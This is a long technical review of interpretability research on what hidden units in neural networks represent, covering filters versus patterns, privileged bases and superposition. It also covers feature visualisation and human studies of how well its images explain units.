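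For one common type of classifier, the average similarity between weights and signal was 0.66 for individual time points and 0.84 for whole channels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The channel figure may be higher partly because it is based on averages of the weights' absolute values, which hide wrong signs. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes stand in for the signal, but that it is hard to know whether they do in a given problem.

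### Measuring the difference in an image classifier

Nobody has specified which quantity a hidden unit should extract, so Kindermans and colleagues treat the unit's own weighted sum as that quantity. They split each input x into a signal, which accounts for the whole sum, and a distractor, which contributes nothing to it. Many splits meet these conditions. For any direction u that isn't at right angles to the weight vector w, the vector u(w·x)/(w·u) produces the same sum as x and could count as the signal.

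To choose between candidates, they subtract the estimated signal ŝ(x) from the input and check whether the remainder still predicts the unit's sum:

ρ = 1 − max over v of corr(w·x, v·(x − ŝ(x)))

Here v is the weight vector that best predicts the sum from the remainder. If the remainder still predicts the sum well, the estimate has missed part of the signal and ρ is low. If the remainder doesn't predict the sum at all, ρ is 1.

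Suppose the singer and the fan have equal variance. If we estimate the signal along the weight vector, we get (½, −½)y. The remainder is (y/2 + e)(1, 1), whose correlation with y is about 0.45, so ρ is about 0.55. If we estimate it along the pattern, we get (1, 0)y. The remainder is then e(1, 1), which is uncorrelated with y, so ρ is 1.

Kindermans and colleagues applied the measure to VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier. They fitted the patterns on one half of the training images and v on the other, then computed the scores on 50,000 separate images. Random directions, the baseline, scored close to zero. The weight vectors scored somewhat higher in the first layer, which suggests that they are similar to the patterns there. They did much worse in higher layers, and overall they were not much better than random directions. Learned patterns scored far higher throughout the network.

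The patterns score higher partly because of how the measure is defined. For a plain weighted sum, the pattern is by definition the direction that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the sum, so it should score 1 on the images that Kindermans and colleagues fitted it to. The measure also can't expose an estimate that counts the entire input as signal, since there is no remainder. The weight vectors' poor scores are more informative, because they suggest that the units in the higher layers of VGG-16 do a lot of cancelling and that displaying their weights would reveal little about what drives them. This 2017 result covers only one image classifier, so it doesn't establish how large the gap is in transformers.

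### A separate pattern for when the unit is on

A single pattern per unit worked well in the convolutional layers, but in the dense layers it left a considerable correlation in the remainder. Kindermans and colleagues attribute this to ReLU, because of which the weights need to cancel only those distractors that occur when the unit is on. These may differ from the ones that occur when it is off. Their two-component estimator therefore uses one pattern for inputs with a positive sum and another for the rest. The pattern for positive sums is

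a₊ = c₊ / (w·c₊), with c₊ = E₊[x·s] − E₊[x]·E[s]

where E₊ is the average over inputs with a positive sum and E is the average over all inputs. The other pattern, a₋, uses the inputs on which the unit is off. Without it, the remainder would still reveal whether the unit had switched on.

In a variation on the microphone example, y and e vary symmetrically around zero. When y is positive, only the first microphone picks it up, so x = y(1, 0) + e(1, 1). When y is negative, only the second does, with the sign flipped, so x = y(0, −1) + e(1, 1). The weights (1, −1) extract y in both cases. A single pattern estimated from all inputs is (½, −½), which happens to point along the weight vector but describes neither case. The two-component estimator gives (1, 0) for positive sums and (0, −1) for negative ones. The unit is on only when y is positive, so (1, 0) correctly describes what drives its output.

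In VGG-16, the two-component estimator had the best scores in the dense layers and roughly matched the single pattern in all but one of the convolutional layers. Kindermans and colleagues also ran a less direct test. They used each estimator to rank the patches of an image by importance, blanked out the patches in order, most important first, and measured how fast the classifier's confidence in its original answer fell. It fell fastest with the two-component estimator, by a wide margin. The single pattern did worse than the plain weights, despite its much higher ρ.

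Kindermans and colleagues built two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, on this estimator. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, report that these methods showed weaknesses on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of synthetic images in which the location of the signal is known. The benchmark evaluates explanations of a network's final output, so it doesn't directly test the scores of hidden units.

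A toy example from the same paper shows that a single pattern can fail on a non-linear task. It has three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d vary independently around zero. The correct answer is positive if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign and negative otherwise. A network can solve this by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), where x₃ only cancels d. No input covaries with the correct answer, so a single pattern for that answer is zero for every input. The network's local weight on x₃ is x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃, which is rarely zero, even though x₃ carries no signal.

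Gjølbye and colleagues instead compute a separate pattern for each input from the training examples around it. In most of their tests, this method gave fewer false positives than the other explanation methods, but simple edge detectors did about as well or better when the shapes in the images moved and rotated against correlated noise. The size of the neighbourhood matters because, in a very small region, data that vary smoothly in every direction spread almost equally in all of them. The local pattern then turns back into the local weight vector, as with isotropic noise.

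## Whether the axes given by single units are special

A layer's unit axes together form its neuron basis. Anyone who names the units assumes that these axes are better candidates for a name than the infinitely many other directions in activation space. This assumption is provably wrong for some layers, and for others it depends on the nonlinearity, the data and how many features share the layer.

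### Mixing the units of a linear layer

Take two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and nothing between them, so that the second layer's outputs are W₂·W₁·x. Choose any matrix R that has an inverse, such as a rotation. Multiplying by R and then by R⁻¹ changes nothing, so

W₂·W₁ = (W₂·R⁻¹)(R·W₁)

The rows of R·W₁ are the weight vectors of new units, each a mixture of the old ones. W₂·R⁻¹ undoes the mixing, so the old and new networks give the same output for every input.

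Suppose that the first layer has two units with the weights (3, 4) and (4, −3), and that the second layer passes on only the output of the (3, 4) unit. If we replace the two units with their sum, (7, 1), and their difference, (1, −7), the second layer can compensate by taking half of the first new output minus half of the second.

| Input | Old units | New units | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|
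| (3, 4) | 25, 0 | 25, −25 | 25 |
| (7, 1) | 25, 25 | 50, 0 | 25 |
| (4, −3) | 0, 25 | 25, 25 | 0 |

The second network has no (3, 4) unit, so a meaning found for that unit in the first network would not apply to any unit in the second, although the two networks do exactly the same thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that such a layer has no privileged basis, because nothing in the network's design sets the unit axes apart from other directions. One of their examples is the residual stream of a transformer. In their view, asking whether a unit is interpretable only makes sense if the basis is privileged.

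A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom to mix units. With a ReLU between the two layers, the input (3, 4) still gives 25 in the original network. In the network with mixed units, the ReLU turns 25 and −25 into 25 and 0, and the output drops to 12.5. The only mixtures that still leave the output unchanged are reordering the units and multiplying a unit's output by a positive constant while dividing the next layer's weights for it by the same constant, and both keep the same set of axes.

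The axes of a ReLU layer differ from other directions, but that alone doesn't make them meaningful. One reason for features to line up with the axes is that when a feature has a unit to itself, the bias and the ReLU can suppress the unit's weak responses to everything else. If the feature is spread over several units, each ReLU acts on a mixture of features.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) give a more geometric version of this argument in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. In a layer of two units, the cases in which only the first sum is positive fill a quarter of the plane. ReLU flattens that quarter onto the first unit's axis, so the first unit alone has to represent everything in it. They predicted that units which are often active while the others are off would be easier to interpret. In one layer of an image classifier, the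 units whose activity most closely followed the rest of the layer did tend to have the lowest interpretability scores.

### Moving the preferred axes

In an ordinary network, the axes of the units are also the axes along which the nonlinearity acts, so it is hard to say which of the two attracts the activations. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated them. Bird's networks use tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, but apply it along tilted axes b₁, b₂, … instead of the unit axes:

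σ(x) = Σ tanh(x·bᵢ) bᵢ

The version used in the experiments adds a correction that lets the number of directions vary. The networks were small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input from a narrow middle layer. The inputs were handwritten digits or small colour photographs.

To see where the middle layer's activations cluster, Bird rotates a cone through the plane containing each pair of axes and measures the share of activation vectors inside it. In the main experiment, the cone extends about 26 degrees to each side of its center line. If the activations cluster around the axes, the share rises whenever the cone passes one.

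Before training, few activations fell inside the cone. After training, the count rose when the cone pointed along the tilted axes used by tanh. In a network with ten middle units, Bird repeated the count with random axes and with the ordinary unit axes, and neither gave a regular signal. These networks had no nonlinearity before the middle layer, so tanh couldn't have pushed the activations towards its axes directly. Training must have adjusted the weights to suit the tanh that followed. This is good evidence that the unit axes owe their special status to the nonlinearity.

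The activations don't always settle on the axes, though. When Bird spread the tanh over one more direction than there were units, the activations of the small networks gathered between the directions, while those of the larger ones gathered around them. Clustering around a direction also doesn't establish that the direction has a clear meaning. Bird describes a few hand-picked directions as grandmother neurons. One of these is strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs, horses and trucks, among others, which Bird reads as woodland against sky and water. That may be a real property of the pictures, but it is much less specific than a cell that responds to one person.

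### Random directions against single units

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were the first to test whether units are more meaningful than other directions, and they concluded in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that units aren't. They picked out the images that gave a chosen unit its highest outputs, using only images that the network had not seen in training. They then did the same for a random direction v, ranking the images by the projection of the layer's activations onto v.

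For a network trained on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues show the images that most strongly activate each of four units and four random directions. One unit's images share a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction's images share a loop at the lower left. The results for AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, look similar. They conclude that the information is in the space as a whole rather than in the individual units. But they judged the similarity by eye, and they give no counts and no ratings by people who didn't know which images came from units.

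Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgment with a count. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Their procedure for each unit is as follows:

1. Record the unit's output at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
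2. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image, and mark the region above the threshold.
3. Compare this region with the pixels labelled with each concept, over the whole collection, by dividing the number of pixels in both by the number of pixels in either.
4. If the best score is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts that at least one of its units detects. Bau and colleagues computed this score for the 256 units in conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They then rotated the activations with a random 256 × 256 rotation matrix and counted again, treating each rotated axis as a unit. The rotated axes detected 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations in the same direction reduced the number by less.

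The rotation destroyed no information, since the next layer can undo it, as in the linear case. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same project, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the layers above the rotation to check that a network can learn from the rotated representation. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. Ten more random rotations on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, again lowered the number of detectors.

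These results are compatible with those of Szegedy and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. A direction's ten top images can share a visible property even if the direction responds to many other things slightly further down the ranking. Bau and colleagues' score covers everything above the threshold in the whole collection. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated direction whose top image patches consistently contain heads, but whose score is lower than that of the best single unit for heads. The count also includes each concept only once, so a hundred directions that all detect the sky add only one concept.

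Bau and colleagues' test also has weaknesses. Its threshold score of 0.04 is low. If a unit's region and a concept's region have the same area, they need to overlap by only 8%. A unit can therefore count as a detector without being selective or readable enough to deserve a name. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the counts but not the ranking of networks. The test doesn't count units that pick out something absent from its list of concepts. In a check that doesn't depend on the list, people looking at the top patches found valid descriptions for 194 of the 256 units in conv5.

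The advantage of the axes also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs during training, they found far fewer detectors, although accuracy was about the same. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes while it learns.

### Directions that do better than units

Random directions are a weak baseline for testing whether single units are special. In a layer of 256 units, each unit accounts on average for 1/256 of a random direction's squared length, so the direction mixes nearly everything the layer represents. Single units could be easier to interpret than such mixtures without being the best directions available.

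Klindt and colleagues compared units with directions chosen to fit the data. They took the activations of a 256-unit layer in ResNet50, a classifier they used on small photographs. They grouped these activations with k-means, an algorithm that places each point in the group with the nearest centre, and used each centre as a direction. To score a unit or direction, they took the five images that activated it most and averaged the similarity between them, as measured by another network. The k-means directions scored higher than the units, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 directions. Directions from a sparse autoencoder scored between the two.

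Klindt and colleagues also added together the activities of every possible pair of units. Most pairs scored lower than the higher-scoring unit in the pair, but a good fraction scored higher. The units with the highest scores gained the least from being paired. This is roughly what one would expect if some features are each represented by a single unit and others are spread over several.

The size of the advantage should be read with caution. The score is only a rough stand-in for human judgment. It agreed moderately well with people's choices in the early layers of the classifier and less well in later ones. It is also based only on top images, like the inspection by Szegedy and colleagues. In some of the analyses, the top images for a centre are those nearest to it, which have to agree in all 256 coordinates, while the top images for a unit need to agree in only one. Most importantly, k-means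 directions already scored higher than units in an untrained network. Training did shift what the directions represented from simple properties such as colour towards the category of the object, but the advantage itself doesn't show that the network learned to place its features along those directions.

These studies are compatible, and together they rank the directions. Unit axes detect more concepts than random directions do, but some directions that mix units have more coherent top images than most unit axes. All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, although *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) also found that the original axes of language models differ from rotated ones.

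### More features than units

The nonlinearity favours the axes, but according to the superposition hypothesis, a network leaves its features off them because it has more features to represent than units. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If the angles may deviate slightly from 90 degrees, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with n.

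Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to draw. Its input is a list x of five numbers, each of which is the strength of one feature. A feature is usually absent, with strength zero, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the five numbers into two and tries to restore them:

h = W·x, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of one feature in the two-dimensional middle layer. The features differ in importance, meaning that errors in some count more than errors in others.

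When all features are present all the time, the network represents the two most important of the five at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, in directions that form a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, the directions are 72 degrees apart. If the first one lies along the first axis, the five features at full strength have the following coordinates on that axis:

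1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

A ReLU unit that reads this axis outputs 1, 0.31, 0, 0 and 0.31 for the five features in turn, so it responds to three of them. An output of 0.31 could mean the second feature, the fifth, or the first at about a third of its strength. Elhage and colleagues' middle layer has no ReLU, so its basis isn't privileged and the pentagon can lie at any angle. But no rotation would make such a unit respond to only one feature, because any axis has at least two of the five directions on its positive side.

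A unit that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. This can happen without superposition, when there are enough units for every feature but the features don't line up with the units' axes. A better choice of axes would then give each feature its own axis. With superposition, no choice of axes can do this, because there are more features than units.

Sparsity, the fact that each feature is usually absent, is what makes the arrangement affordable. Suppose that only the first feature is present, at full strength. The products of h with the five directions are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU at the output removes the negative values, and a negative bias can remove the two values of 0.31. If the directions have a length of 1.2 and the bias is −0.45, the result is almost exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. (The bias has a price: a feature at half strength comes out at only 0.27.)

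With two features present, the method can fail completely. The first and third directions add up to 0.62 times the second, so the middle layer has the same values when both of those features are present at full strength as when only the second is present at a strength of 0.62, and the later layers' outputs can't differ between the two cases. Two or more features are present together in 81% of inputs if each is present half of the time, but in only 8% if each is present 10% of the time. A network that gets that 8% wrong can still do well on average.

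The role of the nonlinearity is visible in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For a version of the network without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write it, up to constants, as

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls when a feature gets a direction of length 1. The second rises whenever two directions are not at right angles. In this version, it is never worth representing more features than there are dimensions. With the ReLU, and only feature i present at full strength, the terms in the second sum become Iⱼ·ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Directions more than 90 degrees apart then cost nothing as long as the bias isn't positive, which explains why opposite pairs appear first.

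In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the middle layer as well, which gives it a privileged basis. They trained networks with ten features and five middle units, a thousand for each level of sparsity, and examined the one with the lowest loss:

| How often each feature is present | What the five units represent |
|---|---|
| at least 50% | five features, one per unit |
| about 20–50% | three features with a unit each, three more shared by two units |
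| 15% | two features with a unit each, five more shared by three units |
| 12% | one feature with its own unit, six more shared by four units |
| 5–8% | eight features, all shared |
| at most 4% | ten features, one for each pair of units |

The same architecture can have units that each represent a single feature, units that don't, or both, depending on the data. Elhage and colleagues warn that their toy network doesn't really need the middle ReLU and bypasses it when possible, and that it is unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks. Still, the toy models show one way polysemantic units can arise, and they are the main motivation for using sparse autoencoders to look for directions instead of interpreting units one by one.

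### Whether directions are the right basic element

In all of these studies, a feature is a direction, whether or not it lies along a unit's axis. Black and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is the wrong starting point, because directions cannot describe how a network uses its nonlinearities. They proposed using polytopes instead, which are regions of inputs that switch on the same units. When they multiplied the activations in a layer of an image classifier by a constant, the activation vector kept its direction, but what the later layers represented changed. They also reported that polytope boundaries are denser between inputs with different meanings, and that regions of activation space can have a single meaning where directions have several.

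Scaling an activation can reverse the sign of a later layer's output. Suppose h measures how far the activations extend along some direction, and a later layer computes ReLU(h) − 3·ReLU(h − 2). The result is 1 when h = 1 and −2 when h = 4. This reversal depends on the bias of −2. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a layer's activations by a positive constant multiplies every later sum by the same constant, so no unit switches on or off.

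All this is compatible with the view that features are directions. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The features can be nonlinear functions of the input, and later layers need not respond in proportion to a feature's strength. Elhage and colleagues argue for directions because a unit in the next layer can pick out a feature with one weighted sum, which it couldn't do if the feature were represented nonlinearly. They also believe nonlinear representations are generally inefficient, but admit that this is an intuition. The polytope account is also difficult to apply, because there are too many polytopes to inspect one by one. Researchers have to group them, and a shared direction is one obvious way to do so.

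Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, still look for directions, but in a space other than activation space. They argue that a direction in activation space shows only that the network separates two kinds of input at that point, not that it uses the difference. A later layer with weights of zero could map both kinds to the same output. They call a property spurious if the network represents it but the property does not affect the output.

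Their alternative is the centroid, which describes what a part of the network does to a given input. If J is the matrix of the rates of change of that part's outputs with respect to its inputs, the centroid is

μ = Jᵀ·1

where 1 is a list of ones. In other words, it is the sum of the local weight vectors v(x) of all the outputs. For a part with only one output, the centroid is v(x) itself. All inputs in a polytope have the same centroid, and the hypothesis is that features are linear directions among the centroids.

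To test this, Walker and colleagues coloured pictures of clothing in ten colours and varied how closely the colour matched the type of garment, which the network had to recognise. When the match is poor, colour is useless for the task, but a classifier trained on the network's activations may still detect it. They report that centroids are less likely than such classifiers to reveal these unused properties.

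The complaint about activations is fair, but researchers can also address it without centroids, by changing the activations along a direction and checking whether the output changes. Summing over the outputs also has drawbacks. If a network distinguishes two classes with the outputs s and −s, their local weight vectors cancel, so the centroid is zero for every input, however well the network works. The sum also depends on the output axes. Rotating the outputs by R and having the next layer compensate with R⁻¹ leaves the network's function unchanged but generally changes its centroids.

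## Feature visualisation: finding inputs that strongly activate a unit

Feature visualisation means finding inputs that give a hidden unit a high output and asking what they have in common. Researchers can use it even when they can't make sense of the unit's weights. The inputs may come from an existing collection of pictures, or a computer may construct them from scratch, which is called activation maximisation.

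### Constructing an input step by step

Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes:

1. Start with random noise, giving each pixel an independent random brightness between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's sum with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the image a small step in the direction of the gradient.
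4. Rescale the image to the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the sum hardly rises any more.

Steps 2 and 3 replace the image x with x + η·∂h/∂x, where h is the unit's sum and η sets the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses this update. Step 4 adds a limit, because without one even a plain weighted sum has no maximum. A survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), defines the goal without such a limit.

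For a hidden unit, the gradient is the local weight vector v(x), which changes whenever an earlier unit switches on or off. Take the hidden unit from the earlier example, which adds the output of A and subtracts twice the output of B. With inputs of length 5 and η = 0.5, a search might go like this:

| Step | Image | First-layer units that are on | Hidden unit's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (4.95, 0.71) | A and B | 12.6 |
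| 1 | (3.78, 3.27) | A | 24.4 |
| 2 | (3.54, 3.53) | A | 24.7 |
| limit | (3, 4) | A | 25 |

The search can fail from a different starting point. At (−5, 0), neither A nor B is on, so the gradient is zero and the image never changes. In larger networks, the search may also stop at an image that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

Erhan and colleagues therefore ran each search from nine random starts and kept the best result. They trained two kinds of network on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same image, even for units in the third layer. Some of the third-layer images from the digit networks looked a bit like digits. In one of the photograph networks, the first-layer weights looked like edges, while units in the second and third layers seemed to detect corners, among other things.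 In the other, the first-layer weights didn't look like edges, but activation maximisation found edge-like images for units in the second layer. Anyone who had looked only at the first layer might have dismissed that network as a poor model of photographs.

They also tested whether each image was specific to its unit by feeding it to the other units. Most images activated their own unit much more than the others. This test compares units only on synthetic images, so it can't show that a unit is selective among photographs. With larger patches of 20 × 20 pixels, different starting points no longer led to a single image.

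### Why the images turn into noise

On modern image classifiers, the plain method fails differently. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that the method produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the unit responds strongly, and that tuning the step size doesn't help. The paper relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer.

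Noise can strongly activate a unit because almost invisible changes across a whole picture can add up to a large effect. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit's local weights have an average magnitude of 0.01. Changing every number by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raises the weighted sum by about 15. If only 1% of the picture may change, every number there must change by 1, the entire range from black to white, to produce the same increase. Photographs hardly ever contain such noise, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so training does little to remove the unit's response to it.

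The network's design also contributes to the noise. Many convolutional networks shrink their maps by skipping positions or summarising small blocks. Olah and colleagues say that these operations create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but that they don't fully understand where the noise comes from.

Researchers address this by restricting the search to more natural images, which they call regularisation. They can subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, known as total variation, or blur the image slightly at every step. Both methods suppress noise, but also real edges. They can also shift, rotate or scale the image slightly at random before every step. Patterns that depend on the exact position of single pixels lose their effect when the image moves, but a curve or an eye still activates the unit. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, scale it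 by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and then shift it again at each of 2,560 steps. Earlier work, such as *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), had already combined several forms of regularisation to get clearer images.

A more drastic option is to use an image generator, a second network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search then changes this list instead of the pixels. Generators give the most lifelike results, but as Olah and colleagues point out, it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator. If the picture shows a dog on a lawn, the unit may respond only to the dog, and the generator may have added the lawn because dogs in its training pictures often stood on one.

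Olah and colleagues also measure the size of each search step differently. They describe the image by waves of different frequencies instead of by pixels, and scale these waves so that all have equal energy in typical images. They also remove the correlations between colours. The resulting images look much better, although they can't tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as regularisation.

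The distinction between filters and patterns suggests an answer for a plain weighted sum. This is a derivation, not a claim from their article. Write the picture as x = S^½z, where S is the covariance matrix of the data, so that all directions of z have equal variance. If g is the gradient with respect to x, the gradient with respect to z is S^½g. A step of η·S^½g in z changes the picture by

S^½(η·S^½g) = η·S·g

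For a plain weighted sum, g is the weight vector w, so every step moves the picture along the pattern, S·w, rather than along w as an ordinary step would. The search still maximises the same quantity, but if it stops after a fixed number of steps, it ends at a different picture, which is a form of regularisation. For hidden units this holds only one step at a time, because g keeps changing.

Recent papers use the same techniques. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO, which keeps the strength of every wave fixed and changes only how the waves line up. The paper says that this keeps the image within the range of natural ones. This claim is too strong, because waves with the right strengths but random alignment produce a cloudy texture that doesn't look like a photograph. *SALVE* (2025) combines a penalty on large pixel values, total variation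 and random transformations. The first paper maximises the summed activation of a group of units that contribute to a prediction, and *SALVE* maximises the activation of features from a sparse autoencoder, so neither applies feature visualisation to one unit at a time.

### Taking examples from a dataset

A simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those that give the unit its highest outputs. Erhan and colleagues considered this first and saw two difficulties. Someone has to decide how many photographs to keep and how to work out what they share, and it isn't easy to see which part of each photograph causes the high output.

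Olah and colleagues think the main advantage of synthetic images is that optimisation separates what causes a unit's output from what merely occurs together with the cause. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will probably all show whole dogs, whereas a synthetic image might show only eyes. But a single optimisation run gives one extreme example, while photographs vary more and a researcher can also look at those that activate the unit moderately.

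To get more variety, Olah and colleagues construct several images at once and add a reward for differences between them. The synthetic image for one unit in InceptionV1 shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the unit responds to the top of a dog's head. With the reward for variety, some images have no eyes and one has upward curves, so the unit more likely responds to the texture of fur. The photographs that activate the unit broadly confirm this, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. Another unit responds to many kinds of ball, and a third is polysemantic, responding to cats, foxes and cars. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar search to find which changes to an image a unit ignores.

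The reward for variety can add things to the images that have nothing to do with the unit. Olah and colleagues give eyes as an example. These additions make it harder to tell whether the unit responds to eyes.

Choosing photographs by a cutoff causes problems of its own. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that most photographs above a high cutoff lie only just above it, so a slightly different cutoff can select quite different examples. They propose to keep every photograph but to give more weight to those with higher activations:

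new probability of x = p(x)·exp(β·s(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the natural probability of the photograph, s(x) is the unit's activation on it, β sets how strongly activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Among all collections with the same average activation, this one differs least from natural photographs, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

For example, suppose that a unit's activation is 0 for 90% of photographs, 1 for 9% and 2 for 1%. Selecting everything above 0.5 gives an average activation of 1.1, and so does the weighted version with exp(β) = 11:

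| Activation | All photographs | Above the cutoff | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 29% |
| 1 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 39% |

The weighted collection contains nearly four times as many of the strongest examples, and its divergence from the natural distribution is 1.51 instead of 2.30. But 29% of its photographs don't activate the unit at all, so they could easily mislead someone who doesn't know their activations.

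In a two-dimensional test with an artificial score, the weighted version also stayed closer to the original distribution and changed less when the target moved. At the highest target, it differed from the original distribution by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for the cutoff. At the lowest target, the share of examples just above the cutoff was almost the same for both, so the advantage depends on how rare the selected examples are. To produce pictures, Zhou, Luo and colleagues steer an image generator with the activation of a learned feature, which again makes it hard to separate the generator's contribution from the feature's.

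### How well people can predict a unit's output

If these images explain a unit, someone who has seen them should be able to predict how the unit responds to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method. They treated a whole channel as the unit and averaged its output over all positions.

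Participants saw reference images with very high and very low activations for a unit. They then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. One had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one, so the task was about as easy as the experimenters could make it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs, which were meant only as a baseline. They were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment with 23 participants, people who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy dropped to 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

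Synthetic images do help, since participants without any reference images were close to chance. Photographs may have helped more partly because a photograph is easier to match with another photograph than with a synthetic image. But the same difficulty arises when people use feature visualisation to predict how a classifier treats real pictures. The results also held for units that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret. Accuracy for those units was slightly higher than for randomly chosen ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

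This task doesn't really test the claim that synthetic images isolate causes. If dogs' eyes and dogs' faces nearly always appear together, a participant can choose the right photograph without knowing which of the two the unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore changed the task. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covered. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. There were 50 participants per condition, recruited online, and each saw only one type of reference image:

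| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 60% |
| nine synthetic images | 67% |
| photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |

Synthetic images did no better than photographs on a task designed to show their supposed advantage, and participants given either did only slightly better than those given no reference images. Participants without reference images could reach 60% because covering the main object usually lowers the activation more than covering the background. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible gets 63% right. Two of the experimenters took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so the low scores weren't due to carelessness.

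Accuracy varied widely between units. Zimmermann and colleagues show one unit that apparently responds to yellow and black, for which participants did well, and another whose reference images have no obvious common property. For most units, accuracy was close to chance or just above it. The task's use of a fixed-size square could also lower scores for every type of image, because the square may cover only part of what the unit responds to, or a lot that it doesn't respond to. Participants did better when the two copies differed more in activation.

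These experiments cover only one network, from 2014, but newer networks don't seem easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a large experiment with nine networks and the two most common interpretability methods. Neither larger networks nor more training data made units easier to interpret, and units in the latest networks seemed harder to interpret than those in older ones.

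Many researchers have relied on feature visualisation nonetheless. Zimmermann and colleagues cite, among others, work on curve detectors in InceptionV1 and on "multimodal neurons" in a network trained on images and text. The results for people show that a clear-looking synthetic image isn't enough to establish a unit's name, and that the name needs to be tested on other inputs. They don't show that the units in these studies have the wrong names.

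### How a network processes its own visualisations

Synthetic images may help so little partly because they affect the network differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues checked this in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one known category, such as a breed of dog. If the synthetic image for a category shows what the unit responds to in photographs, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of that category do.

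They chose ten categories at random and constructed ten synthetic images for each. In every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for a synthetic image and those for a photograph of the same category. A rank correlation is high if both images activate the same units most strongly, whatever the exact values. They rescaled the results so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and two photographs of different categories score 0, and left out the few layers in which these baselines were almost equal.

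The synthetic images scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the network, meaning that their activations were no more similar to those of photographs of the same category than the activations of unrelated photographs were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Other measures of correlation gave the same result.

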